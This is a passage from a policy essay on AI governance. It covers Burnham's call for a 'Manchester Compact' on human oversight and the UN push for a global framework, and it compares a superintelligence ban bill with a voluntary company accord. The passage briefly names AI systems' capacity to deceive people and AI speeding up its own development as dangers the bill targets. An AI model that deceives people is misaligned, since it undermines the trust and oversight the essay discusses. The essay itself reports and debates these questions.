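On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wants these principles before a British AI bill,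 which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

International rules would answer the objection that a national pause only moves dangerous work abroad. But a country that waits for everyone else gives the most reluctant government a veto, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar and Burnham disagree about whether domestic law or a treaty should come first. Casar thinks domestic law makes a treaty more likely. Burnham seems to think domestic law is more useful once a treaty exists. A country could do both by passing a law that takes full effect only when its main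 rivals adopt similar rules, much like the conditional promise that Trazzi requested from Google DeepMind.

### The ban and the accord compared

The ban bill and the voluntary accord are opposite answers to the same danger.

| Question | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Voluntary accord |
|---|---|---|
| Was the risk serious? | Yes, though extinction remains a forecast | Yes, for the same reasons |
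| Did the measure fit? | Partly, because the list of traits reaches too far | Weakly, because companies can break their promises |
| Were dissent and costs heard? | Not yet, and nobody has estimated the costs | Companies had a voice, but the process required no public hearing |
| Was there room to revise? | For the pause yes, for the ban only through a new law | Yes, perhaps too much |
| Whose interests prevailed? | Nobody's so far, since it has not passed | Mainly those of the companies and the administration |

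Both responded to break-ins that had already happened and to signs that AI was speeding up its own development. The bill's weakness is that it covers the capacity to deceive people, which is so common that including it turns a targeted ban into a general one. The bill also covers automated AI research and help with biological weapons, which are close to the dangers that frighten experts.

The accord relies on companies' promises, and the record of earlier promises is discouraging, as Sanders and Casar pointed out when they announced their bill. Meta had said it would "stop development" of a system it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors complained that none of the three took meaningful steps to do so after the break-ins. The companies could reply that their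 conditions for stopping had not been met, but each company judges for itself whether they have been. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed would help only if they could publish their findings without a company's permission.

Neither measure was weighed against a serious estimate of its costs. Casar mentioned medical breakthroughs, but the sponsors have not said how many a pause might delay or for how long. The administration treats every restriction as a step towards losing to China and has not estimated the cost of an accident that a restriction might prevent. A committee could ask the same witnesses about both costs at a hearing.

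Companies and presidents can revise an accord quickly, which is useful if the danger proves smaller than people feared. But this also makes an accord likely to weaken as public attention fades, as Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of 2023 did. The ban is more likely to last, because ending it would take another act of Congress, and legislators would have to defend that vote.

The bill might also help some of the companies it is meant to restrain. During the pause, a company could keep selling the models it had already released, and no rival could release a better one. If Congress narrowed the list of traits enough to keep today's models legal, as Reason's criticism would require, it would also protect the companies that sell them from competition until the department opened.
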